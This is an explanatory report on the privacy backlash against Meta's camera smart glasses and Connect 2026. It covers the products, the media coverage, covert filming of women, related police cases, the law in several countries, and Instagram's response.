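# The privacy backlash against Meta's smart glasses and the company's response at Connect 2026

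## Meta's smart glasses and what Connect 2026 announced

Smart glasses are spectacles with small speakers, microphones and a wireless link to an AI assistant built into the frame. Most models also have a camera. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells more smart glasses than any other company and calls its own "AI glasses". In 2026 Meta faced months of complaints that people wearing the camera models were filming others without their consent. The complaints were continuing when Meta held its next big product launch on September 23 at Connect, its yearly conference for developers and press in Menlo Park, California.

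### What the glasses contain and do

Meta put three frame styles on sale under its own name in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches its own smart glasses brand at $299*, all three have the same 12-megapixel ultrawide camera, 3K video (roughly 3,000 pixels on the long side) and five microphones for voice commands and calls. The battery lasts a little over eight hours of mixed use, and a charging case extends that to about 40. The speakers sit in the arms and leave the ears open, so a wearer can hear music and traffic at once. A small LED on the front of the frame, the recording light, comes on when the camera takes photos or video and is supposed to alert people nearby.

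To take a picture, the wearer presses a button on the frame or asks aloud. The microphones also pick up spoken questions, which the glasses send through the wearer's phone to Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta AI replies through the speakers. If the question is about something in view, such as a plant or a menu in a foreign language, the camera takes a picture and the glasses send that too. Many of these requests go to Meta's servers because a frame that weighs about 50 grams has little room for computing. One model, the $799 Meta Ray-Ban Display, adds a small screen in the right lens. The wearer controls it with an included wristband that reads electrical signals from the muscles.

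### From Ray-Ban Stories to Meta's own brand

Meta's partner is EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. Broadly, Meta provides the electronics and software, and EssilorLuxottica provides the frames, lenses, brands and many opticians' shops. People had not wanted to be seen in earlier face-worn computers, and the partnership solved that problem. It also made the glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, so a person sitting opposite has to look quite closely to notice the camera lens in the corner of the frame.

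The first product, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in September 2021, a few weeks before Facebook renamed itself Meta. It took photos and short videos and played sound. Its 2023 successor, Ray-Ban Meta, added the conversational assistant and was the first to sell in large numbers. During 2025 the partners added two sports models under the Oakley name (Oakley Meta HSTN and Oakley Meta Vanguard), the Display, and a second generation of Ray-Ban Meta. The second generation started at $379, and Meta kept the first on sale at $299. By then EssilorLuxottica (2025) was describing Ray-Ban Meta as the best-selling AI glasses in the world. In March 2026, EssilorLuxottica (2026) and Meta jointly announced Ray-Ban Meta Optics, a line of styles for people who need prescription lenses.

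Meta's June 2026 frames were the first to carry its name alone. They started at $299. EssilorLuxottica still made them, but The Next Web pointed out that the new brand gave Meta direct control over pricing and distribution.

EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025. The Daily Upside's *With Cheaper Smart Glasses, Meta’s Playing to Win in Wearable AI* put Meta's share of that year's smart-glasses shipments at 76%. These figures don't measure how people use the glasses. In their joint press release for Connect, which ran as 24matins' *EssilorLuxottica et Meta continuent de développer la catégorie des lunettes IA* (2026), the two companies said that Ray-Ban Meta owners still use audio more than any other feature, so most owners probably aren't filming all day. Still, complaints about hidden cameras matter more when the device is a mass-market product that an optician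 will sell to anyone.

Meta has strong reasons to protect this business. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has long held that wearable AI will replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*. The Daily Upside observed that Meta had raised its spending forecast for the year to $145 billion despite few results from its AI effort so far, and that the glasses gave it a head start on rivals. OpenAI and Apple are both working on AI devices, and some of Apple's would have cameras.

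### The announcements of September 23

Zuckerberg's keynote lasted about an hour. Its main subject was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched two weeks earlier, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026*. Meta also presented five groups of hardware, one of which was its first pair of smart glasses without a camera, Ray-Ban Meta Audio (Ray-Ban Audio for short).

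The joint release gave no prices. *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the price of Ray-Ban Audio, and a companion article, *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* (Gangwar, 2026), covered the camera models. *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro* (Herrera, 2026) gave the price of the VR Glasses. Meta left the price of the Muse Charm, a pocket device for talking to the agent, open until December 1, when *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026) reported it.

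| Device | Starting price | Release, as of early December 2026 | Camera | Microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | $449 | On sale since the announcement | Yes | Yes |
| New Meta-branded frames (Adventurer, Capri, Nova) | $249 for the Adventurer | Launched at Connect | Yes | Yes |
| Ray-Ban Audio | $349 | October 13, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,299 | Not yet out; due in spring 2027 | Probably, to track hands and eyes | Yes |
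| Muse Charm | $299 | On sale since December 1, 2026 | Apparently | Yes |

The third-generation Ray-Ban Meta refines the second. Gangwar found the same 12-megapixel camera and 3K video in a slimmer frame with a nine-hour battery. The companies added a button that the wearer can set to call up Meta AI at once, the Aviator shape, and a new cat-eye style, Zena. CoRRiENTE's *「Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3)」本日発売、カメラやAI、音声機能を強化* (2026) reported that the glasses went on sale the same day. The Meta-branded frames gained two new shapes, Capri and Nova, and two designs made with the singer LISA. By December 1, the product menu on Meta's website listed both LISA designs and the Clubmaster version of Ray-Ban Audio.

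The price of the flagship rose from $379 for the second generation to $449 for the third, while the lowest price in the Meta-branded range fell from $299 to $249. The cheapest pair has a camera, and the camera-free Ray-Ban Audio costs $100 more. The two also differ in brand and build, so the extra $100 is hardly a premium for privacy. But by lowering the entry price, Meta was widening the market for camera glasses at the same event where it introduced an alternative to them.

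The VR Glasses matter less to the privacy dispute. Their frame weighs about 100 grams, a fifth as much as Meta's current Quest headset. Horaczek (2026) explained in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* that the processor, battery and storage have moved into a puck that clips to the user's pocket. Huamani and Ortutay wrote that Meta's glasses and goggles respond to voice and to eye and hand movements. Hand tracking normally requires a camera, but Meta is selling the VR Glasses for films, games and work across several windows, which people mostly do sitting down at home, and people nearby are unlikely to mistake them for ordinary sunglasses.

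The joint release on 24matins also promised better camera functions, a hearing aid feature for American adults with mild to moderate hearing loss, and guidance for cyclists and public-transport users. It listed ten more countries and territories where the glasses would go on sale, including Poland and the Philippines, and announced that orders for the Display were open in France, Italy and Germany. Only one sentence dealt with privacy, stating that Meta would bring Private Processing to the glasses later in the year. This system answers AI requests in the cloud and is meant to keep Meta itself from reading them.

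### Wearers and bystanders

That promise is good news for some people and irrelevant to others, and the distinction between wearers and bystanders matters throughout the dispute. The wearer owns and uses the glasses, having chosen to buy them and accepted Meta's terms, and has an app with settings for what they store and share. A bystander is anyone nearby whom the glasses may pick up on camera or microphone without that person's agreement, such as a stranger on a train, a colleague at the next desk or a guest at dinner. Bystanders have no account or settings, and may well not know there is a camera in the room.

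Meta makes the same distinction in its marketing. When it launched the June frames, it promised settings that let owners control what they share and, separately, "built-in safeguards to respect the privacy of people around you."

Wearers and bystanders also have different privacy concerns. Wearers worry mostly about what Meta keeps, which of its staff or contractors can see it, and whether Meta uses it to train AI. Bystanders worry first about the wearer, who can film them and post the result, and then about Meta for making this easy. A safeguard that addresses one group's concerns can be useless to the other. If a man films a woman on a beach, keeping his requests secret on Meta's servers protects his privacy but not hers, because he still has the video. The recording light is there to alert her and does nothing to protect his data.

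The interests of wearers and the people around them sometimes conflict. Glasses that could recognise faces would help a wearer who forgets names, but they would take away the anonymity of everyone the wearer looks at. In other cases, both groups lose privacy. If a contractor reviews a clip from a wearer's living room, it may show both the wearer's home and a friend who, unlike the wearer, never had the chance to read the terms.

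### Muse and the Muse Charm

Muse mainly increases the risks for wearers. It is an AI agent, so it can carry out tasks through accounts the user connects to it as well as answer questions. In the demonstrations that Huamani and Ortutay described, it planned travel, booked reservations and ordered groceries, and Meta has signed up partners such as OpenTable and Spotify. An agent that can use someone's accounts can collect far more information about them than an assistant that only identifies plants, and it can act in their name. A leak or a mistake would therefore do more harm than an embarrassing photo.

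Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described the agent's design at its September 8 launch. Each user's agent runs on Meta's infrastructure in its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer that Meta designed to be private to that user. A separate system, Sentinel, screens the agent's dealings with the outside world. It allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Sentinel controls what the agent does but not what Meta can see. By default, Meta may use the queries people send to its models, and users who object have to find the setting and turn it off. Meta was also working on a confidential version whose contents it could not see, which it aimed to release before the end of 2026.

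Muse Spark is the AI model that has powered the glasses' assistant since the summer, and Muse is the agent. The joint release said the agent would come to every pair in the two companies' range, but only in the United States. On the glasses, one company would handle both a person's connected accounts and requests made through a camera and microphones on that person's face. None of this seemed to hurt demand for the agent. Herrera reported in September that the Muse app had reached first place in Apple's American App Store.

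The Muse Charm is a keychain device with the same agent. Zuckerberg introduced it at the end of the keynote, when Meta had built only a few working units. He presented it as the quickest way for people without glasses to talk to Muse and show it what is around them, which suggests a built-in camera, as does Gangwar's reading of the first pictures. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), the finished device has its own 5G connection and a touchscreen of about two inches that mostly displays the agent's mascot. Bell reported that the first year of mobile service is free and that buyers have to order the device through their agent.

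Meta markets the Charm as a notetaker as well as an agent. This raises privacy concerns for bystanders, because a device that takes notes on a conversation picks up what everyone in it says. Ray-Ban Audio has no camera, so it can't be used to film people covertly, but its microphones may still capture the speech of people nearby.

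## How AFP, the Los Angeles Times and others reported the criticism

Much of the coverage of Connect came from three news agencies: Agence France-Presse (AFP), Reuters and the Associated Press (AP). Agencies sell their reports to other outlets, which often add their own headlines, so a single report can look like several. The Reuters stories on Connect, for example, appeared on the Utah news site KSL and in Singapore's Straits Times. The Los Angeles Times also reported on the criticism of the glasses, as did technology sites and trade magazines. Most outlets mentioned privacy, but they differed in how much weight they gave it.

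### AFP's preview and launch report

On the day of the keynote, the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard published a preview, *Meta to unveil new AI smart glasses amid privacy concerns* (Ayobami, 2026). It appears to be AFP's work, since it includes a remark a Meta executive made to AFP and other outlets a year earlier. The opening contrasted the billions Meta had spent on AI with the "growing pushback" it faced. Meta also had trouble unrelated to cameras, as Amazon had that week blocked it from using AI bots to shop for users automatically, although Instacart, Shopify and Expedia had agreed to work with Muse.

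AFP discussed the glasses later in its article, under a subheading with the nickname "pervert glasses", which it attributed to unnamed critics. It recalled that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, had dismissed such worries in 2025 by predicting that social norms would form around the glasses. It then covered Meta's more recent statements about the recording light.

The nickname had spread to the trade press. Gangwar used it, in quotation marks, in an Android Authority headline the next day, and he himself called cameras on the temples a "privacy nightmare". But he also wrote that the Muse Charm was so cute it might convince him to use Meta's AI. The nickname is decent evidence of how some people feel about the glasses, but not of how often wearers film covertly.

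The launch report, which also seems to be AFP's, ran in CNA as *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback* (2026) and in Hürriyet Daily News under the same headline. Its first sentence set the camera-free model against worldwide concern about privacy and about people filming women and girls without their consent. The mention of women and girls made it more specific than the preview. The report also kept privacy at the top of the story, even though there were new products to describe.

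### Reuters and the Associated Press

Reuters led with privacy in its coverage before the event. On September 22, its *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reported that companies betting on AI devices were fuelling privacy fears that could slow adoption. Aditya Soni's preview followed on the morning of the keynote, published by KSL as *Meta expected to unveil smart glasses without camera as privacy concerns grow*. It opened with the camera-free glasses and the concern that people could use AI devices to record others without consent.

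Soni quoted only one outsider, the market analyst Linda Sui of Smart Analytics Global. She doubted that removing the camera would resolve the privacy concerns and asked why anyone would buy such glasses instead of Bluetooth earbuds. Soni didn't quote any privacy campaigners or people who had been filmed by wearers. Both Reuters stories treated privacy largely as a business problem that might hold back a growing market.

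At AP, Huamani and Ortutay led with Muse and Zuckerberg's optimism about AI. They gave privacy one clause, in a paragraph about Ray-Ban Audio, saying that video recording had raised concerns because some users recorded people without permission. They were firmer than much of the longer coverage because they stated as fact that some wearers do this, without attributing it to critics.

Timing explains much of the contrast between the two agencies. Soni wrote before Meta had announced anything, so he had leaks and an existing controversy to work with, while AP had a keynote to report. After the event, Reuters also led with a gadget, the Muse Charm. Its launch report, published in The Straits Times as *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026), mentioned the privacy backlash several paragraphs later and returned to it in a section near the end. Herrera's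 launch report for Fortune contained no privacy criticism, although Fortune published a separate article that day on smart glasses, privacy and the hardware race. Of the three agencies, only AFP kept privacy in the first sentence after the launch.

### Documented cases and general concern

Actual cases support the claim that wearers film people without permission. In August, CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026) reported on a woman who spoke out after someone secretly filmed her. *Meta doubles down on AR glasses amid privacy storm* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, cited a French investigation into misuse of the devices. Below its copy of the Reuters launch report, The Straits Times linked to a story about Singapore police investigating a video of a man who allegedly trailed female students while wearing smart glasses.

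These cases come from three continents and support AFP's description of the concern as global and its emphasis on women, but they don't show how common the behaviour is. The preview on KSL gave Meta's 2025 sales but no count of incidents and no survey, so the "growing" in "growing privacy concerns" is based on accumulating lawsuits, restrictions and news stories. Other manufacturers may share some of the blame. Information Age reported that low-cost imitations were selling quickly alongside Meta's glasses, and bystanders can't easily tell them apart.

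Restrictions on the glasses are also real events, but they are weaker evidence of misuse. Soni wrote that several British restaurants, pubs and theatres were restricting their use. A day later, Reuters used the stronger phrase "bans at some UK venues" in its launch report. Information Age listed swimming pools, cinemas, and sensitive parts of airports and government facilities among the places where filming with the glasses was not allowed. Such rules show that the people in charge were worried, but they may have adopted the rules as a precaution, before anyone had misused the glasses there.

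Soni described a proposed class action in California that accuses Meta of misleading users about privacy protections. The plaintiffs allege that after recordings reached Meta's servers, human annotators training its AI viewed and labelled footage of private moments, including people changing clothes. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. Meta contests them and plans to defend itself.

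This suit is mainly about wearers' privacy, while the British pubs were worried about bystanders. KSL presented the two complaints in consecutive paragraphs as examples of concern about privacy, so readers could easily have taken them for one problem.

By the following week, reports routinely mentioned privacy even when covering products it barely affects. MediaPost's *Meta To Launch VR Glasses Amid Wearables Backlash* (2026), an item on the VR Glasses, began by noting that lawsuits and privacy concerns plagued Meta's wearables business. That fairly summarized the company's situation, but nobody had made any accusations about the VR Glasses, which were still months from release.

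The worry about Ray-Ban Audio was also general, though Reuters did establish that the glasses give bystanders no clear signal when they record sound. Jitesh Ubrani, a research director at the market research firm IDC, told Reuters that people could therefore still misuse audio or record it without consent. Sui expected microphones to trigger similar concerns to cameras, "although likely to a lesser degree". Neither analyst cited a case, and one was unlikely because the glasses weren't on sale yet. Their argument is reasonable, since a recording of a conversation can be as intrusive as a photo, but it is a prediction.

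### Why Meta left out the camera

Reporters also differed over whether Meta had built the camera-free glasses because of the criticism. AFP used the word "amid", which means only that the two happened at the same time. But Reuters' launch report described the glasses as "designed to ease" the backlash, and a photo caption on KSL described them as a response to privacy concerns. On the technology site BGR, Kashif (2026) also presented them as a response in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*. Gizmodo went furthest, interpreting the whole event as a public-relations cleanup.

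Meta told Reuters that privacy was not the only reason for the design and that a market exists for smart glasses without cameras. This is a partial admission that privacy was one of the reasons. The company also repeated its claim that audio was the glasses' most popular feature. Atallah (2026), in *Will Ray-Ban Meta’s new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?*, attributed that claim to the company rather than stating it as fact.

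Reuters reported that taking photos and video also ranks among the most popular features, so leaving out the camera might reduce demand. Both statements can be true, since people may listen to music every day and still want a camera at the weekend. Removing the camera also allowed a thinner frame, and the battery lasts 12 hours, against nine for the latest Ray-Ban Meta. Meta probably had several reasons for the decision, including privacy. Information Age suggested that there was "much more" behind it than the popularity of audio, but supported this mostly by describing the controversy, which is evidence of timing rather than motive. The article was also unreliable on some details of the launch, such as calling the Muse Charm screenless when Reuters had reported a touchscreen.

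### What Meta's executives said and left out

In their launch reports, AP, Fortune and Reuters quoted no keynote remarks about privacy. Zuckerberg opened by acknowledging that people in the industry disagree about the future, and told the audience that at Meta "we are optimists because we believe in people". He then argued that the safe path is to distribute advanced AI widely, with "the right checks and balances", rather than leave it in a few hands. He was responding to other AI executives. Huamani and Ortutay noted that rival companies had recently called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and that Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from them.

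Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, spoke about making agents accessible to everyone. Zuckerberg introduced the Muse Charm and praised it as "always available to talk to", a description that could worry people who wonder when the microphones are on.

Reporters choose what to quote, so Zuckerberg may have said something about privacy that they left out. But Reuters had led with the subject that same morning and would have had good reason to quote such a remark. Zuckerberg also acknowledged other criticism on stage. According to Herrera, he said Meta had heard that many people were less interested in wearing a headset, so it had built a new kind of VR device. None of the three reports quoted a similar acknowledgement about cameras.

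Outside the keynote, Meta did address covert filming. CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* (2026) reported the company's main claim in early September, three weeks before Connect. The headline attributed the claim to Meta, but the summary on the same page described the upgrade, without attribution, as a way to block users from filming people without their consent.

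Kashif described the change to the older models as making the recording light harder to hide. If it works, bystanders who look at the glasses can tell that the camera is on, but the wearer can still film them without their consent.

Ray-Ban Audio doesn't offer bystanders even that much. Ubrani argued in the Reuters launch report that Meta needed a way to warn people of a recording even when it was "just" audio. Meta's comments in the same report explained why it had made glasses without a camera but didn't address his point.

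## Filming strangers without their consent

The complaint that did most to turn people against Meta's glasses is that men have worn them to secretly film women and have posted the clips for other men to watch. Police and prosecutors have also pursued wearers for spying on children and filming sex. News reports often group these cases together, but the law treats secretly filming a conversation in a shop very differently from secretly filming someone in a bedroom.

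### From the approach to the upload

A man who wants to film a woman secretly would presumably press the button on the frame before he approaches her, since she might hear a spoken command. Pressing it looks much like straightening a pair of glasses, and afterwards his hands are free. The camera beside his eye points wherever he turns his head. If he looks at her while they talk, the video shows her face from conversational distance, and her only warning is the recording light.

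In Doughty Street Chambers' *Through the looking glass*, the London barrister Frederick Powell explained that the glasses can hold the video until the wearer uploads it to Meta's app on his phone, where he can trim it, caption it and post it to Instagram or TikTok. He can also stream live from the glasses to Facebook or Instagram, as Hong (2026) noted in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, so the woman can be online while she is still talking to him.

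The clips tend to follow a pattern. 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* describes clips in which a man walks up to a woman in a shop, outside a café or on her way home from a bar and tries a pickup line. She laughs nervously or tells him to go away, and he carries on. Yaktu's *À Paris, des enquêtes après des femmes filmées à leur insu* (2026) reports that e-Enfance, a French association that runs a helpline for victims of online abuse, described much the same pattern. The association added that the man often tries to provoke the woman or make her uncomfortable, presumably because that makes a better video.

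Some videos of women filmed without their consent also help sell products, so the women are in effect appearing in advertisements, unknowingly and unpaid. SBS's *When a stranger flirted with Amy* reported on a man in Sydney whom several women accuse of filming them without consent. He sells dating advice through an online coaching platform for $99 a month. Stephanie Wescott, who studies gender and education at Monash University, told CNN that such videos usually lead viewers to products such as coaching, retreats or supplements.

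### Three women's accounts

*So-called ‘manfluencers’ are filming themselves trying to pick up women*, a CNN article by Tanno and Scatola, describes how a stranger filmed Toluwa Omitowoju in an airport lounge in Washington, DC. He started talking to her while she was waiting for a flight, and she agreed to exchange numbers. At home she looked him up and found that he had posted many videos of himself trying to pick up women in airports. He then sent her his footage of their conversation, saying he wanted to "run it past" her, and tried to persuade her to let him share it. He posted it although she never explicitly agreed. Later another stranger, at a market in Washington, pushed a phone in her face and asked if she was the woman in the video.

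In August she told CBS News that the clip had probably been viewed more than 200,000 times across all platforms. CBS reported that she discovered the filming when friends, and people she hadn't spoken to in years, sent her the video. CNN reported that the man sent it to her first. Both accounts could be true if she learned of the filming from him and of the video's publication from her friends. In both, he asked for her consent only after filming her, if he asked at all, and by then her refusal had no practical effect.

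Dilara, 21, was on her lunch break from a London shop when a man approached her with a pickup line and followed her into a lift. He asked for her phone number, and she didn't realise his glasses were recording. The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok, according to Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm that summarised the BBC's January 2026 investigation. It also exposed her number, which led to a stream of unwanted messages and calls. According to further BBC reporting quoted by 404 Media, on what appears to be the same case, men rang to insult her for weeks, and some came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details.

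The BBC called the third woman Alice to protect her identity. A man wearing smart glasses filmed her in a London shopping centre, and the footage later appeared online. When she asked for its removal, she was told this was "a paid service". Powell recounted that police opened an investigation but dropped it for lack of information.

Alice's case comes close to extortion. Powell explained that under English law, a demand for money to take down a video may be blackmail, depending on the facts. Prosecutors would have to show that the man made the demand "with menaces", meaning some kind of threat. Offering to delete a video for a fee implies a threat to leave it up otherwise, but nobody has tested that argument in her case. Her single account also gives little idea of how often men ask for payment.

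Another woman, a DJ in Texas, became suspicious after describing her encounter to her sister, then messaged the man and asked him not to post footage of her. He posted the video by the next morning, and it had more than 23 million views when CNN published its article. A streamer, also in Texas, told the Star-Telegram that she learned of a clip of herself only months later, and that the man who filmed her had edited it to make himself look more courteous. He denied following her around the shop and accused her of seeking attention, and viewers can't tell from the clip who is right because he chose what it shows.

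A woman's options at this point depend mostly on the platform. A man filmed Anne-Marie, a British events organiser, while she was on holiday in Malta. She told CNN that police in Malta and Britain said they could do nothing. She reported the video to Instagram and TikTok, and both eventually took it down. That is a better result than Alice got, but a clip can spread in a day, and other accounts can copy it before it is removed.

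These accounts continued after Connect. On November 6, Tech Times UK's *A Woman Was Secretly Filmed at Work* (2026) reported that a customer wearing Meta's glasses had filmed Michelle De Jager at her job, and that the video had nearly five million views. She said it left her feeling exposed and uncomfortable around customers. Workplaces may come up so often in these accounts because shop workers can't easily walk away from customers.

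### The nickname

It is unclear who coined the nickname "pervert glasses". Sataua (2026), in *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans*, credited it to the internet in general. The New York Post (2026) had used it in a headline by April 14, about a month after Wired reported on pickup artists and aspiring influencers who secretly filmed women with the glasses.

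Fortune's writers differed on what the name refers to. Sataua connected it with pickup and prank videos, while Hong connected it with recordings of people undressing, which come up mainly in the separate dispute over who reviews wearers' footage. Sataua's explanation fits the early evidence better, since the Post's headline was about men who film women and post the footage. Ben Egliston, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told 404 Media he was surprised by how firmly the label had stuck. He thought it might put people off wearing the glasses but warned that public sentiment "is not a governance mechanism".

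### What the Sydney study measured

The main academic study of these videos is *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'* ("rizz" is slang for charm), a preprint that Egliston, Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic and Marcus Carter published in August 2026. They searched Instagram for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use, and collected 350 public videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. Each video had to show someone approaching a woman in a public or semi-public place without any earlier sign that she was interested.

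*Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports that researchers classified around 60% of the interactions in a subset of covert videos shot from the man's point of view as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to leave. In around 43% of the videos analysed, women faced abusive comments online, and some commenters revealed personal details. Hong's article for Fortune applied the 60% figure to the whole collection of videos, which the university's account does not support.

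The team also found that harassment was more severe where the filming was more covert. Men who already intend to harass someone may prefer a camera she won't notice, so this doesn't establish that hidden cameras make men behave worse. The finding does suggest that banning only obvious filming would miss the worst videos.

The sample limits what the percentages can show. The researchers searched for pickup content, so they were likely to find unwelcome approaches, and the results can't show what share of wearers behave this way. They also kept videos that looked staged, reasonably, because staging is hard to confirm and staged clips can still make the behaviour seem normal. Some of the "women filmed without consent" may therefore have been acting.

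Meta told CNN that "small numbers of users" misuse its products. The proportion may be small, but 1% of the seven million pairs sold in 2025 would still be 70,000 pairs. Information Age reported on a survey of more than 1,000 Australian adults, led by Fareed Kaviani of Monash University, in which 58.6% of respondents owned and used smart glasses. Among these owners, 17% admitted recording people without consent or recording in prohibited places. That includes filming a stranger on a beach, but also filming friends at dinner without asking or recording a song at a concert that bans cameras. The figure therefore can't show how many owners harass people, but it suggests that recording without consent is not rare.

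### Police and prosecution cases

The investigations most closely related to the pickup videos are in France. On September 18, the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed to Reuters that it had recently opened at least one criminal investigation after complaints of sexual harassment linked to a social media trend (Colliander, 2026, *Åklagare utreder AI-glasögon*). On September 22, the day before Connect, RTL's *Lunettes connectées* (2026), drawing on AFP, reported "several" investigations.

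Investigators are looking at breaches of privacy and, where a man also touched a woman without her consent, sexual assault. A breach of privacy carries up to two years in prison, according to UNN's *У Франції розслідують випадки прихованих зйомок жінок за допомогою "розумних" окулярів*. The e-Enfance association has received about 30 reports connected with such videos. AFP's account, published in Denmark as B.T.'s *Frankrig undersøger brug af intelligente briller til at filme kvinder* (2026), did not identify the brand of glasses the men wore. They may well have been Meta's, given its large market share, but this is a guess.

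The American cases concern children. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) gives the fullest account of one from August, in which witnesses at a spray pool on Boston Common told police that a man was recording children with a phone and camera sunglasses. Some said he had followed a family who had been changing their children behind towels. When people confronted him, he took off the glasses and tried to break them. In September the man, a registered sex offender, pleaded not guilty to a further 69 charges, as CBS News' *Convicted sex offender accused of photographing children at Boston Common Frog Pond* also reported.

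Police in Milton, Georgia, say a man used camera glasses to record a 13-year-old girl's bedroom window. The recording also showed a dog, and officers later saw a matching dog in the suspect's home, according to WSB-TV's *Smart glasses used to spy into teen girl’s bedroom, police say* (2026).

The evidence is thinner for Spain, South Korea and Japan. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) lists arrests in Barcelona in May 2025 and Girona that November, an investigation by Seoul police in July 2026, and the arrest in the same month of a self-described teacher in Hyogo, Japan. YAC News is a campaigning website and doesn't name the article's reporter. The headline also attributes the cases to Meta's glasses, although AFP had not identified the brand in the Paris case. The entries are specific enough to check against police statements, but they don't yet deserve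 the same confidence as the French and American cases.

At least one person in Britain has pleaded guilty over such filming. Powell cited press reports that a man admitted voyeurism at Warrington Magistrates' Court after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent. He received a fine. The brand of the glasses was again unclear.

The Warrington, Boston and Georgia cases would be serious whatever camera the men had used. They support the claim that offenders find camera glasses useful, but they hardly test whether secretly filming a conversation in a public street is a crime, which the Paris investigations might do.

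### What the law allows

In the United States, people may generally film in public places where nobody can reasonably expect privacy, and the First Amendment usually protects their right to do so. A CNN reporter explained this in a broadcast transcribed by GoTranscript as *Smart Glasses Spark Concern Over Covert Public Filming (Full Transcript)*. The same freedom lets bystanders film the police.

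Separate rules apply to sound. American law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, and that party can be the wearer, as The Mary Sue explained. A man who records himself chatting up a woman can therefore give the consent himself. Florida and some other states require everyone's consent for private conversations, but a court might well decide that a chat in a busy airport isn't private.

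English law has no specific offence of filming someone in public without consent, but the privacy lawyer Jamie Hurworth said in Payne Hicks Beach's *Women filmed secretly for social media content and then harassed online* that being in public doesn't necessarily make a person "fair game" for filming and uploading. Powell outlined the possible claims. For misuse of private information, a court asks whether the woman filmed had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression. She has a stronger case if the man filming singled her out and published the video to mock her than if she merely walked through the background. Repeated filming can amount to harassment. Voyeurism law covers private acts recorded for sexual gratification, so it would rarely apply to filming a conversation in a shopping centre.

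Data protection law may reach further, because an identifiable face or voice is personal data. It exempts purely personal or household use, such as a family video that stays in the family. A creator who makes money from videos of strangers would struggle to claim that exemption, and would then need a lawful basis for recording and publishing them. In the Australian state of New South Wales, recording private conversations without consent carries up to five years in prison, but WABC Radio pointed out that the law is harder to enforce in public settings.

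Powell points out that a woman may have a good legal claim but no one she can realistically sue. British privacy law developed around newspapers, which have addresses, lawyers and money. The man behind a pickup account may use a false name, live abroad and have few assets. Britain's data protection regulator can't award her compensation, and its online safety regulator doesn't order platforms to remove individual posts. She can go to court to identify him, but that takes time and money, and the clip keeps spreading in the meantime.

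### Instagram's measures

That leaves the platforms with most of the practical power, and Meta owns one of the two that matter most here. In July 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised a user who asked that it would remove posts that take advantage of people and harass them, such as pickup videos. Sataua reported that Meta had also removed accounts that broke the policy. According to Hong, some of the accounts that Instagram disabled had millions of followers.

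Removing a large account matters because it takes away the audience that makes the filming worthwhile. But almost a month after Mosseri's promise, 404 Media's reporter easily found pages of videos in which men with smart glasses approached women who seemed unaware of the camera or who told the men to stop. Instagram was also recommending clips of people antagonising shop workers.

The wording of the policy may explain some of this. Mosseri promised to act against harassment, but a moderator looking for threats, nudity or insults may see only an awkward conversation. The Sydney researchers called such videos "borderline" for that reason. The clip often doesn't show that the woman didn't consent, so Instagram may not learn of it until she complains, which she can't do until she knows the clip exists. The measures also don't apply to copies on TikTok.

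### The comparison with phones

Meta usually defends the glasses as one more recording device. In a statement to CNN, the company asked people to use them respectfully, "as with any recording device, including phones". Meta spokesman Tracy Clayton told the BBC that the "onus is ultimately on individual people", according to Open Magazine's *How Meta Turned a Pair of Sunglasses Into the Most Controversial Camera*.

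Much of this is right. People filmed strangers covertly with phones long before Meta sold glasses, and far more people carry a phone than wear the glasses. A phone can zoom in from across a beach, while the glasses' ultrawide camera works best close up. Phones don't usually have a light on the back that comes on whenever they record video. The man in Boston allegedly used both a phone and the glasses. And once a clip is on TikTok, the woman in it suffers the same abuse whichever device filmed her.

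The comparison is weaker for a face-to-face conversation. To film someone's face with a phone, a man normally has to point it at her, and she can object, turn away or leave. With glasses, he can film her throughout the conversation while looking her in the eye, with his hands in his pockets. Gene Kang, a lawyer at Rivkin Radler, told Hong that a person who sees the phone and does nothing might have given implied consent. That argument is much harder to make if she never notices the camera.

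A reporter for CJR's *Always On* (2026) accompanied Jonathan Choe, a news influencer, as he looked for evidence of alleged voter fraud around Los Angeles. Choe used a phone and a camera drone, but on the way into Skid Row, an area where many homeless people live, he switched to Ray-Ban Meta glasses so that he could record without people noticing. One man's choice proves little about wearers in general, but Choe evidently didn't consider his phone and drone equivalent to the glasses.

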